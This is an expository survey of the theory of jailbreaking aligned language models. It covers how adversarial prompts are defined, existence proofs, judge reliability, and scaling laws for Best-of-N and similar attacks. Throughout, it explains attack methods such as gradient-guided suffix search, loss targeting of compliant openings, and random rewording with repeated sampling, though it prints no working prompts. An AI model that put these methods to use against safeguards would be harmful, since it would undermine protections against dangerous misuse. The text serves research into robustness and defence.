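# How hard it is in principle to find adversarial prompts against aligned language models

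## What the attacker searches for, and what "hard" can mean

A language model is a program that continues text, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. Developers usually train these models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a biological weapon, while answering others. A model trained this way is called aligned. An adversarial prompt, or jailbreak, is an input that makes an aligned model produce output its training was meant to prevent. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies jailbreaks as attacks by the model's user.

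People have found jailbreaks since ChatGPT's early days, but it is much less clear how much work finding one has to take, or whether a developer could make that work prohibitive. Cryptographers have done this with ciphers. Even when everyone knows how a cipher works, recovering the key takes more computation than any attacker has. Finding a jailbreak might one day be just as infeasible, or defenses might only last until someone searches harder.

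### Tokens and refusal training

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats until it draws a stop token. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 make a reply with probability 0.09. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can get a refusal on one try and an answer on the next.

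Developers first train a base model on a huge amount of internet text, which gives it no particular tendency to refuse. They then fine-tune it on instructions paired with good responses. The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare replies, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training shifts the first model towards replies that score well. Refusals come mostly from these later stages, which make the model likely to refuse requests like those it was trained to refuse. But developers can train on only a sample of possible inputs, and an attacker can submit any input.

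### The search problem

Let *M* be the model and *q* a harmful request that *M* refuses when asked plainly. Let *J* be the judge, a procedure that decides whether a reply counts as a success for the attacker. The attacker wants a prompt *p* such that *J*(*M*(*p*), *q*) = true.

The judge compares the reply with *q* without using *p*. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak robustness, explains that the attacker may have changed the wording so much that *p* no longer shows the original request. Since replies are random, a fuller version of the problem is to find the *p* that maximises the probability of success, as in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025). Alternatively, one can fix a threshold ε and accept any prompt whose success probability exceeds it, an option that Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) mention for randomised models in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially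 aligned?* The choice of ε changes the problem substantially. A prompt that works one time in a hundred fails a strict threshold, but an attacker who can submit it repeatedly needs only about a hundred tries.

Even finding out what a single prompt can do takes a lot of work. In *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025) fix the prompt and ask whether any sufficiently likely reply to it would satisfy the judge. If the software chooses among the ten most likely tokens at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible replies of 20 tokens.

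In a commercial service, *M* is also more than one neural network. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system, which adds classifiers that check the conversation for harmful content as the reply is generated. The formula stays the same, but *M* now stands for the whole system, and *p* has to get past the classifiers as well.

### From a yes or no to a score

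If nearly every candidate fails, a judge that only returns true or false gives the attacker nothing to steer by. Attackers therefore swap it for a number. The usual choice is the probability that the model begins its reply with some fixed compliant opening *t*. In the form that *TAO-Attack* (2026) gives, the attacker keeps the request, appends a suffix of *m* tokens, and looks for the suffix that minimises the loss

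*L* = −log Pr[*t* | request + suffix].

A loss of 4.6 (in natural logarithms) means the opening has a probability of 1%, and a loss of 0.7 means about 50%. The attacker can use the loss to tell which of two failed prompts came closer to working.

Carlini and colleagues explain why it is better to target the opening of a harmful reply than the whole reply. Many different replies would satisfy the attacker, so there is no single text to aim at, and testing a long reply means generating it token by token, while testing an opening takes one pass through the network. In their experiments, a model that had begun harmful output continued it on its own. But according to *TAO-Attack*, aiming at a fixed opening often produces replies that still contain refusals or only look harmful, so a prompt can score very well and still fail the judge.

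In theory, the judge can be an ideal predicate. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) use one in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* and state that it "is not implementable". In practice, researchers use a trained classifier or another language model, and the choice greatly affects the results. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared automatic judges with human majority votes on 596 replies. A dedicated classifier caught 97.4% of the replies that people considered successful attacks, while three general language models caught between 6% and 65%. The choice of judge can also change which target looks more vulnerable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an attack that succeeded on 24% of requests against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% under a ChatGPT judge.

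A judge's false alarms accumulate when an attack makes many attempts and needs only one success. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested commercial models using an automatic judge they had built, which wrongly flagged 2.3% of unsuccessful replies in a validation sample. At that rate, if the errors were independent, a hundred harmless replies would give a 90% chance of at least one apparent jailbreak. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) recommends collecting several positive verdicts per request before calling the model broken.

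### How large the space is

Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the attacker may choose any string of 20 tokens. There are 100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings, so singling one out takes about 332 bits, or 332 yes-or-no choices. A 256-bit cryptographic key has only about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and nobody expects to find one by trying them all.

The larger search space does not make the prompt harder to find than the key. GCG, a gradient-guided attack from 2023, optimises a suffix of exactly this length in 500 steps of 512 queries each, according to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). That is 256,000 queries, or about 2¹⁸, in a space of 2³³² candidates. The size of the space limits only an attacker who tries candidates blindly in order. The size also depends on how the attacker describes the candidates. Timm and colleagues assembled theirs from 67 known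 building blocks, which gave hundreds of millions of valid combinations, or less than 30 bits.

### Four questions

"How hard is it to find an adversarial prompt?" runs together at least four questions:

1. Does a successful prompt exist, within the permitted length?
2. How dense are successful prompts, that is, what share of candidates succeed under a stated way of drawing them?
3. How much computation does it take to find one?
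4. What does finding one cost in practice, in money, time and the risk of getting caught?

Three toy searches, each over 10¹⁰⁰ possibilities, show how much difficulty can vary. The first is a combination lock with 100 dials of ten digits, which opens for only one combination and gives no sign when a guess is close. The second is a smooth hill with a single summit. Each point on it is a string of 100 digits, and the searcher can see its height, which is the number of correct digits. The searcher changes one digit at a time and keeps any change that increases the height. The third is a haystack in which one in every thousand straws is a needle, with no slope to guide the search.

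| | Successes | Density | Tries needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combination lock | 1 | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | about 5 × 10⁹⁹ on average |
| Smooth hill | 1 | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | at most about 900 |
| Crowded haystack | 10⁹⁷ | 1 in 1,000 | about 1,000 on average |

A success exists in all three cases. The lock and the hill have the same density of successes, but finding one is hopeless with the lock and takes an afternoon on the hill. The hill and the haystack need about the same number of tries for unrelated reasons, so a defender would have to respond to them differently. Hiding the height would ruin the search on the hill but make no difference in the haystack.

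Practical difficulty also depends on how many attempts the attacker can make. If one prompt in a thousand works, finding one is easy when attempts are free and unlimited. If the provider bans an account after 50 failures, each account has only about a 5% chance of success, and the attacker will usually have to keep opening new ones.

Work by Carlini and colleagues shows how the first question differs from the third. They built test cases in which brute force guaranteed that an adversarial input existed, and the best automated text attacks of the time failed to find it. They concluded that the failure of those attacks was not evidence that a model was robust. More generally, anyone can check a successful search, but a failed one is conclusive only for the part of the space it covered, as Lin and colleagues point out for their own version of the problem. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set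 aside the third and fourth questions. They give the attacker ample computing power and ask only whether a defence falls. They warn that if a cluster of graphics processors can break a defence in a day, that defence is nowhere near as hard to break as cryptography.

### What the attacker sees, and what counts as winning

The difficulty of the search depends on how much of the target the attacker can observe. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute derivatives, as anyone can with an openly released model. With score-based access, the attacker gets output probabilities for each query, which is enough to compute the loss *L* above. With decision-only access, the attacker sees only the reply and has to get a score another way, such as by having a second model grade how close each reply came to the attacker's goal. NIST notes that prompts found on an open model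 sometimes work on a closed one, so an attacker with decision-only access to the target may search using white-box access to a substitute.

The attacker's goal also varies. Single-request success means finding a prompt that works for one given request *q*. A universal jailbreak is a single template that works for most harmful requests in a domain, so the attacker can insert new requests without searching again. A universal jailbreak is harder to find, because an attacker could have a separate prompt for every request and still have no template that works across them.

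"Most" has no agreed value. Timm and colleagues require a prompt to work on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first prompt to get all five of its biosafety questions answered from a clean chat without setting off moderation. A few months later, OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) doubled the reward. The choice of rule can change a test's main result. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' tests, attackers found five prompts that each got answers to more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives, but none that got all eight answered in close to full detail.

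A static attack is fixed in advance, while an adaptive attack changes in response to the target or its defence. Timm and colleagues count an attack as adaptive (they say "dynamic") if it searches repeatedly against the live target, as GCG does. But Nasr and colleagues require the attacker to redesign the method for the particular defence, which rules out off-the-shelf GCG. They also assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a convention that security researchers call Kerckhoffs' principle.

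### The vocabulary of hardness

Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. For a problem of size *n* = 100, an algorithm that takes *n*³ steps needs a million steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰. The first runs in polynomial time, which theorists treat as a rough proxy for "feasible".

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, however long the proof takes to find. Most theorists believe that NP is larger than P, though nobody has proved it. In prompt search, the question is whether some prompt, up to a certain length, succeeds. A successful prompt is itself the proof of a "yes", since one can run the model on it and look at the result. This fits the definition of NP if the prompt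 is short and a computer can test for success quickly. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a version of the problem is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as anything in NP. The paper limits the prompt's length to a polynomial in the length of the desired answers, and its test of success is the loss on a target answer, which a computer can calculate quickly. The ideal judge of Villa and colleagues would not meet the condition that the test be quick to run.

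Worst-case hardness means that no efficient algorithm solves every instance of a problem. Average-case hardness means that efficient algorithms fail on typical instances, drawn from a stated distribution. For example, half of all whole numbers are divisible by 2, so finding a factor of a random number is usually easy, but nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for ordinary computers that factors the product of two large primes. In prompt search, an instance is a model together with a request. A worst-case theorem might rest on contrived models that no company would train, while an average-case theorem would need a usable mathematical description of the models that companies do train.

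Cryptographers need problems that are hard on typical instances for every efficient attacker, including those using algorithms not yet invented. Villa and colleagues apply this standard to AI. They define a system as secure if no polynomial-time attacker can raise its rate of misbehavior more than a small margin ε above its rate without an attacker.

This vocabulary fits a released model poorly, because it describes families of problems that grow without limit, and the model is a single fixed object. If an adversarial prompt for the model exists, then a program that just prints that prompt is a very fast algorithm for finding one. Cryptography avoids this problem by drawing a fresh random key for each user, so that publishing one key does not open everyone else's messages. But millions of people share the same model weights, so a jailbreak that one of them publishes may work for all the others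 until the developer changes something.

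## Must an adversarial prompt exist?

A program that answers every input with the same refusal has no adversarial prompt. Such a program is useless, but it shows that not every possible system has one. So any proof that adversarial prompts exist has to assume something about the model. A developer needs to know whether those assumptions hold for the model it is about to release, which has fixed weights and a limited context window (the most text it can read at once).

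### A model with a badly behaved part

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved (P₋) and one well behaved (P₊):

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

P is the probability that the model gives to a string of sentences, and α is the weight of the bad component before anyone has typed a prompt. It is as if the software picked one of two writers at the start, the bad one with probability α, and every sentence of the prompt were evidence about which writer it had picked. A scoring function rates each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). Three more symbols complete the set-up:

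- γ is a negative number that caps the bad component's expected score. Whatever the prompt, the bad component scores γ or worse on average.
- β says how easily one can tell the components apart. Each sentence drawn from the bad component raises the logarithm of the odds that the bad component is writing by more than β on average, however much bad text came before. (This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two.)
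- ε is the attacker's tolerance. The attacker wants the whole model's expected score to fall below γ + ε.

Under these assumptions, a prompt that achieves this exists, with a length of

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4).

The logarithms are natural and the unit of length is the sentence, not the token.

Suppose α = 10⁻⁶, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01. The odds start at a million to one against the bad component, and each sentence of bad text multiplies them by about 1.1 in its favor. After 138 sentences the odds are even. Another 60 reduce the good component's weight enough to meet the tolerance, for a total of about 198. The proof needs only one text that does this, and if the average text raises the log-odds by more than β per sentence, at least one text must do so.

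If safety training makes the bad component a million times rarer still, with α = 10⁻¹², the length rises only to about 336 sentences. Other defences also add little to the length. If the developer samples 1,000 replies and shows the user only the best-behaved one, the formula gains a term log 1,000, which adds 69 sentences at β = 0.1.

The length depends much more on β:

| | β = 0.1 | β = 5 | β = 20 |
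|---|---|---|---|
| α = 10⁻⁶ | 198 sentences | 4 | 1 |
| α = 10⁻¹² | 336 sentences | 7 | 2 |

Wolf and colleagues estimate β at between 5 and 20 for Llama models, on traits such as agreeableness. Nobody can extract the components from a real model, so they used stand-ins. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to show the bad side of the trait, and used the unmodified chat model as the good component. When they fed the chat model text written by the bad copy, it began to behave badly too after roughly three sentences. They also found that β was about five times larger for the chat model than for the base model. They conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out.

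These measurements show that a model tuned to behave badly writes differently from a good one, and that its text can lead the good model to behave badly too. They don't show that the good model contains the bad one as a component. The paper argues that the tuned model should resemble a true component if the original training data included similar text.

### Which assumption does the work

Wolf and colleagues show that their argument still holds if the divergence β between the components shrinks as the prompt gets longer, provided it shrinks slowly enough for its running total to grow without limit. β might shrink because, after a page of abuse, the good component could start producing abuse too, making the two components harder to distinguish.

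A prompt exists even if the components do not stay apart. The model gives any text at least α times the probability that the bad component gives it. Over *n* sentences of bad text, the divergence between the bad component and the whole model therefore adds up to at most log 1/α, so somewhere in that text the divergence on the next sentence is at most (log 1/α)/*n*. By Pinsker's inequality, the model's expected score at that point is within √(2 log(1/α)/*n*) of the bad component's. A prompt that brings the two scores within ε of each other is therefore guaranteed to exist, with a length of at most about 2 log(1/α)/ε² sentences. With α = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 0.01, that is about 276,000 sentences, or several million tokens, and a limit on prompt length could well exclude it.

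The assumption about γ is harder to do without. The theorem requires a component of the model that stays bad after every prompt, which is a much stronger condition than an occasional bad sentence. Suppose a model writes a bad sentence with probability 1%, independently each time, whatever the prompt. No prompt raises that probability, although resubmitting the same prompt would eventually produce a bad sentence. A component that stays bad would have to write mostly bad sentences in texts of any length, and this model's chance of doing that shrinks towards zero as the text grows. No fixed α above zero fits, so the theorem doesn't apply.

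Whether real models contain such characters is an empirical question. Internet text has authors who are abusive from beginning to end, and a model that imitates them would learn to stay in character.

### Counting safe and harmful replies

Refusal training also tends to leave bad replies possible, at low probability. *Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) traces this to the reinforcement learning stage, which penalises the model for drifting too far from its earlier version. Any reply the earlier version could give keeps some probability, even if the training works perfectly.

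Their main theorem splits a prompt into a concept, which is what the request is about, and a query, which is how the attacker phrases it. The attacker may change only the query. For a harmful concept, the model has a list of *n* possible replies, some harmful and some safe, and its response to a prompt is a point in a space with one probability per reply. If the harmful replies together get a probability of at least *p*, the point lies in the harmful zone. By rephrasing, the attacker can move the point a distance of up to ε. The theorem says that a jailbreak is available with probability at least

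1 − γₛ(1 − Φ(*a*)).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and *a* increases with the share of harmful replies and with ε. The factor γₛ, unrelated to γ above, measures how densely training concentrates models in the part of the safe zone that the attacker can't reach, compared with an even spread.

With 1,001 possible replies, 21 of them harmful, *p* set at 1%, and no rephrasing by the attacker, 1 − Φ(*a*) is about 0.0007. If models are spread evenly, γₛ is 1 and the lower bound on the probability that a jailbreak is available is about 99.9%. But once γₛ passes about 1,400, the bound falls below zero and is uninformative. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, γₛ can easily pass that figure, since confining the models to a region half as wide in every direction multiplies the density by 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Safety training is meant to produce this kind of concentration. Su and colleagues state the condition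 on γₛ, but their title for the theorem, "Jailbreak is unavoidable", omits it.

The result also implies little about a single released model. The probability applies to a model drawn at random from those that training might have produced, but a released model is already fixed and may be one of the exceptions. The theorem also assumes that rephrasing a request can move the response towards the harmful zone, which is much of what one would want proved. The paper explicitly rules out, by assumption, a model that gives every request the same answer.

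### Every output has an input, if inputs are continuous

In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) ask whether a network is surjective, meaning that every possible output comes from some input. Their approach does not require a bad component or a distribution over replies.

A one-dimensional case shows why the answer can be yes. Let *g*(*x*) = *x* + *h*(*x*), where *h* is continuous and always lies between −5 and 5. As *x* runs from very negative to very positive, so does *g*(*x*). Because *g* is continuous, it takes every real value, which means it is surjective. Each block of a modern transformer, the standard design for language models, has the same form. It adds to a vector *x* a correction computed from a normalised copy of *x*. Normalisation keeps the copy within a fixed range, so the correction is bounded. In many dimensions, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem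 shows that such a block is surjective, and a stack of surjective blocks is surjective too.

This applies to a single fixed, finite model. Safety training can't remove the property because it changes the model's weights but not its structure. Jiang and Haghtalab illustrate the property with GPT-2, a model from 2019. They found an input that makes GPT-2's last layer decode to a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article, which could not have been in its training data.

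However, the theorem allows any list of numbers as input, while a user can only enter tokens, each of which the model turns into one of perhaps 100,000 fixed vectors. Prompts of 20 tokens therefore reach at most 10¹⁰⁰ points in a continuous space, and miss nearly all of it. The theorem also covers only a single pass, while a chat model feeds its own output back in. Jiang and Haghtalab say that their theorems don't directly apply to prompt attacks on such models. An attacker who has the weights can feed in vectors directly, but they could also retrain the model. The result matters more for systems with continuous inputs, and the paper proves a version for a robot controller that responds to a stream of observations.

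Prompts made of tokens cannot make every output likely. With a vocabulary of 100,000, there are about 10⁵⁰ prompts of up to ten tokens and 10¹⁰⁰ answers of 20 tokens. Each prompt can give more than half the probability to at most one answer, so almost none of these answers can be made likely by a prompt of ten tokens or fewer. Yu and colleagues prove a general form of this counting limit for prompts much shorter than the answer.

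They also prove a limit on what longer prompts can do when one prompt has to serve several queries. For some sets of queries, no fixed transformer can give every possible set of answers with a small loss, even if the prompt's length grows polynomially with the length of the answers. To prove this, they construct two queries whose outputs become more alike as the prompt in front of them grows, until the model can't give them sharply different answers. This matters for universal jailbreaks because the request that the attacker inserts into a very long template may have little effect on the output.

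The theorem gives a defender little comfort, though, because the answers it shows to be unreachable may all be harmless. An attacker needs only one of the many replies that would satisfy the judge. Jiang and Haghtalab make the same point about surjectivity, noting that a network without this property may still produce every harmful output.

### An argument from incompleteness

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) claims the broadest result, which covers any AI system that works by computation. The paper extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem, that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth, and concludes that for any policy, some adversarial prompts will evade it.

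The proof considers statements of the form "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits". There are finitely many programs of up to *n* bits but infinitely many prompts that a policy should block, so the statement is true for most of those prompts. Suppose that a checker could verify a proof of it for some *x*, with *n* equal to one million. Then a program could go through all prompts and proofs in order and print the first *x* whose proof the checker accepts. Writing the number one million takes 20 bits, so if the rest of the program takes 10,000 bits, a program of 10,020 bits prints *x*. This contradicts the accepted proof that every program that prints *x* is longer than a million bits. The checker therefore can't verify the statement for any *x* when *n* is one million.

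The mathematics is a known theorem of Gregory Chaitin's, but the conclusion about jailbreaks doesn't follow from it. The unprovable statement is about how far *x* can be compressed, and a filter can decide whether *x* is harmful without knowing the length of the shortest program that prints it. Under Vassilev's own definitions, the policy already blocks the prompts in question. The theorem also holds for a filter that blocks every prompt, so it can't imply that some prompt gets through.

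The paper adds a version for finite context windows, which is the one that would matter for a real model, but it has the same gap. The proof of this version also splits into two cases, and in one of them the statement about *x* is false rather than true but unprovable. Cryptography provides firmer results on filters, using different methods.

### What there is to elicit

Even when an adversarial prompt exists, the reply may not be useful to the attacker. A model that repeats text on request will output a harmful passage if the attacker types it in first. A judge given only the reply might count this as a success, but as Jiang and Haghtalab note, this kind of attack can't elicit information that the attacker lacks. Forcing the model to begin its reply with a compliant opening gets the attacker more, but only if the model can supply the rest.

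A developer can therefore try to remove the knowledge as well as the willingness. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tested this by filtering text related to biological threats out of the training data and training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The models lacked the dangerous knowledge and resisted attempts to restore it with up to 300 million tokens of further training on such text. But they could still use the information when it was in the prompt.

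Filtering also weakens one of the existence arguments. Su and colleagues prove that a model which fits its training data well will reproduce the harmful material in it. Their bound on the model's error for harmful prompts is its overall error divided by the share of harmful prompts in the data. If the overall error is 0.005 and the share is 1%, the error on harmful prompts is at most 0.5, where the maximum possible error is 1. If filtering cuts the share to 0.01%, the bound rises to 50, which is above the maximum and therefore no longer limits the error.

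Such a model may still have prompts that stop it from refusing. It would then give a confident but wrong answer, and whether that counts as a jailbreak depends on whether the judge checks the facts. The defence works best for rare technical knowledge. Abusive messages and fraudulent emails require only ordinary language skills, which a developer can't filter out of a useful model.

### From existence to a method

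For a fixed model with a limited context window and no randomness in its replies, you could in principle find out whether an adversarial prompt exists by trying every prompt. Knowing that one exists doesn't shorten that search.

Brouwer's theorem shows that such an input exists but not where it is. Jiang and Haghtalab accept that finding it may be intractable in the worst case, but they take the number of jailbreaks in circulation as a sign that computation is rarely the obstacle in practice.

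Wolf and colleagues come closest to a method for finding adversarial prompts, because their proof builds the prompt from text generated by the bad component. They show that most sufficiently long samples will work if the log-odds don't vary too much from one text to another. Six sentences would be enough at least 90% of the time with α = 10⁻⁶ and the values they measured for agreeableness on Llama 2. But an attacker can't draw samples from a component inside someone else's model, and the researchers approximated that component by fine-tuning the model's own weights. Someone who has only a chat window must find another substitute or search by trial and error, and the NP-completeness theorem of Yu and colleagues suggests that the worst cases of that search are infeasible.

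## How rare adversarial prompts are, and what repeated sampling achieves

The simplest trial-and-error search is to submit randomly drawn prompts until one works. The number of tries depends on how common successful prompts are among those the attacker draws from.

### Density depends on how the attacker draws

Let ρ be the density of successful prompts for one request, under a stated way of drawing them. Since replies are random, a prompt that works half the time counts as half a success, so ρ is the chance that a single try succeeds. If the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in *N* tries is

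1 − (1 − ρ)ᴺ.

The first success takes 1/ρ tries on average, which is why the crowded haystack took about 1,000. About 3/ρ tries give a 95% chance of at least one success.

For the same model, the density of adversarial prompts can vary greatly with how prompts are drawn. Suppose an attacker submits random strings of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, and a string can get instructions for a certain crime only if it begins with the four tokens that name the crime. Up to 10⁸⁰ strings could work, but they make up at most one in 10²⁰ of the total. At a billion strings per second, the attacker would need at least 3,000 years on average to hit one.

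Every rephrasing of the request already mentions the crime, so adversarial prompts can be far more common among rephrasings. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make the rewordings adversarial. For one request, about spreading xenophobia, they estimated that the probability of a harmful reply from the open model Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most successful rewording. Even if the other 24 rewordings never worked, someone who picked one of the 25 at random for each try would succeed 0.76% of the time. That person would need about 130 tries on average, compared with about a million using the original wording.

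Attackers can also draw prompts from a narrower source, such as combinations of the known building blocks that Timm and colleagues assembled. A claim about how rare adversarial prompts are therefore means little unless we know how the prompts were drawn.

### Best-of-N sampling

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) uses random sampling as an attack. A program makes small random typographical changes to a request, submits the result, has a classifier grade the reply, and repeats until it succeeds or reaches a limit of *N* tries. The attack works with decision-only access, and no try depends on the results of earlier ones.

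They ran it on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and manually checked every reply that the classifier flagged. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, gave harmful answers to 0.6% of the requests when each was asked once, unaltered. The attack succeeded on 41% of the requests with up to 100 altered versions of each, and on 78% with up to 10,000. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded on 89% with up to 10,000 versions.

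Some of this success comes from randomness in the replies, not from the changes to the prompt. To separate the two effects, the researchers also submitted each unaltered request 500 times. The altered versions succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as the unaltered ones, depending on the model. But when the researchers resubmitted an altered prompt that had worked, the model usually refused, and the prompt worked again only about 20% of the time.

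Resubmitting the plain request can be enough to get a harmful reply from smaller models. Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful requests from five open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely token, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 samples. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 18%. An automatic judge graded these replies. If it mislabeled one in 10,000 safe replies as harmful, then over 10,000 samples it would wrongly count 63% of the requests that the model never answered.

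### Why the average climbs slowly

For a single request with density ρ, the chance that all N tries fail is (1 − ρ)ᴺ, which falls exponentially with N. Yet Hughes and colleagues needed 100 times as many tries to raise the success rate on Claude from 41% to 78%. The rate rises this slowly because it is an average over requests of very different difficulty.

Suppose that half the requests succeed with probability 10% per try and the other half with probability 0.01%:

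| Tries per request | Easy half | Hard half | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.01% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 0.1% | 33% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 1% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 10% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 63% | 82% |
| 100,000 | 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

About 50% of attacks succeed within 100 tries, because by then they have succeeded on all the easy requests but very few of the hard ones. Putting the average density of 5% into the formula for a single request would wrongly predict 99.4%.

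With requests of many different difficulties, the ones still unbroken after *N* tries are mostly those with a density below about 1/*N*. The shape of the curve at large *N* therefore depends on how many requests have a density close to zero. Let *F*(*N*) be the share of requests still unbroken after *N* tries. Hughes and colleagues found that their results roughly followed a power law, which for success rates near 100% takes the form

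*F*(*N*) ≈ *C N*⁻ᵇ,

where *C* and *b* are constants. With *b* = 0.3, each tenfold increase in tries halves the number of unbroken requests. They fitted the law to the first 1,000 tries and predicted the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text. The predictions were consistently too low for the models that ended up with the highest success rates, and GPT-4o's curve bent slightly, in the direction of faster success than a power law allows.

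### The dispute over the curve

Three papers from 2026 disagree about the shape of this curve at large *N*. They all treat the tries on a given request as independent, but differ on how density varies across requests.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that densities follow a Beta distribution, which covers the numbers from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, *b* and *c*, that set its shape. Then the share of requests with density below some small ρ is proportional to ρᵇ. Since the survivors are roughly the requests with density below 1/*N*, their share is proportional to *N*⁻ᵇ. The exact calculation gives the power law above with *C* = Γ(*b* + *c*)/Γ(*c*), where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial.

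To make a forecast, they try each request *n* times, estimate *b*, and scale up from the share still unbroken:

*F*(*N*) ≈ *F*(*n*) × (*n*/*N*)ᵇ.

They tested this on the same 159 HarmBench requests with two target models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini, two judges and three attacks. One attack makes random typographical changes, another uses a model trained to write adversarial suffixes, and the third uses a model trained to rewrite requests. They used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 tries, with a mean error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which uses each request's observed success rate as its true rate, was off by 12 points because it assumes that a request that fails 100 times will never succeed.

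Which attack worked better also depended on the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes did worse than trained suffixes on the first try but overtook them by the fifteenth. After 1,000 tries, random changes had a success rate of 93%, compared with 75% for trained suffixes.

These tests extrapolate by only a factor of ten. In half of the twelve combinations, the true success rate at 1,000 tries was above 97%, which leaves little room for an error in percentage points. Feng and colleagues also caution that the fitted parameters are specific to one combination of attacker, target, judge and set of requests.

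Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report that the power law can give way to something much faster. Their formula has an extra factor:

*F*(*N*) ≈ *C N*⁻ᵇ exp(−μ*N*).

Here exp(−μ) is the highest probability of a safe reply for any request. If some requests have a probability arbitrarily close to 1, μ is zero and the power law remains. But if even the safest request gets an unsafe reply 0.1% of the time, μ is about 0.001 and the exponential factor dominates after about a thousand tries. The derivation also assumes that the number of requests near this maximum probability follows a power law with exponent *b*.

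In the experiments in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, plain requests gave a power law, while requests with text added by GCG or AutoDAN, another automated attack, gave the faster curve. The paper reports that the main trends held for models from 3 to 70 billion parameters and on two sets of requests. On a stronger model, which the paper calls GPT-Turbo-4.5, the curve stayed close to a power law even under attack.

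To explain the change, Halder and colleagues borrow the spin glass, a physicist's model of a disordered magnet. A reply is a string σ of +1s and −1s. The prompt sets a random strength *J* for each group of *p* positions, and the energy of a reply is

*H*(σ) = −Σ *J* × (product of the σ values in the group),

with the sum running over all groups. Replies with lower energy are more likely, with probability proportional to exp(−β*H*), and at large β they cluster into separate basins. The researchers label some of the basins unsafe, choosing them by a ranking that favours heavy ones. An attack then acts like a magnetic field that pulls replies towards the unsafe basins. Under a weak field, some prompts stay almost perfectly safe, which gives a power law. A strong field gives every prompt some minimum chance of an unsafe reply, and the curve becomes exponential. The calculation shows that one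 mechanism can produce both curves. It is weaker evidence about real models, since strings of two symbols with random couplings are a long way from language and the match with the measured curves is only qualitative.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, rejects both the fixed exponent and this account of the crossover. In Biroli's model, a reply has to get over a barrier to become unsafe. One part of the barrier, *A*, belongs to the request. The other part, *h*, is drawn afresh from an exponential distribution for each variation of the prompt. The probability of an unsafe reply is

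min(1, exp(−*A* − *h*/*T*)),

where *T* is the sampling temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more likely as it rises. Both *A* and the typical size of *h* vary between requests. Two averages, two spreads and a correlation describe this variation, which makes five parameters.

Averaged over variations of the prompt, each request has a density of exp(−*E*), where *E* approximately follows a normal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. Very low densities are rarer under this distribution than under a Beta distribution. The exponent is therefore not constant but grows with the number of tries. At large *N*, with one reply per variation, it is approximately

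log(*N* exp(−*m*))/*s*².

Biroli tested five open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, four of them aligned. The tests on two aligned Qwen models used 400 requests, first with 100 variations of each request and 300 replies per variation, then with 10,000 variations of each request and one reply per variation. On the smaller Qwen model, the measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two tries to above 2 between 100 and 1,000 tries. The five-parameter model, fitted to the first 100 variations, predicted the share of requests still unbroken at up to 10,000 variations to within a factor of about 1.2. The Beta method of Feng and colleagues was off by a factor of 1.7 on one model and 1.9 on the other.

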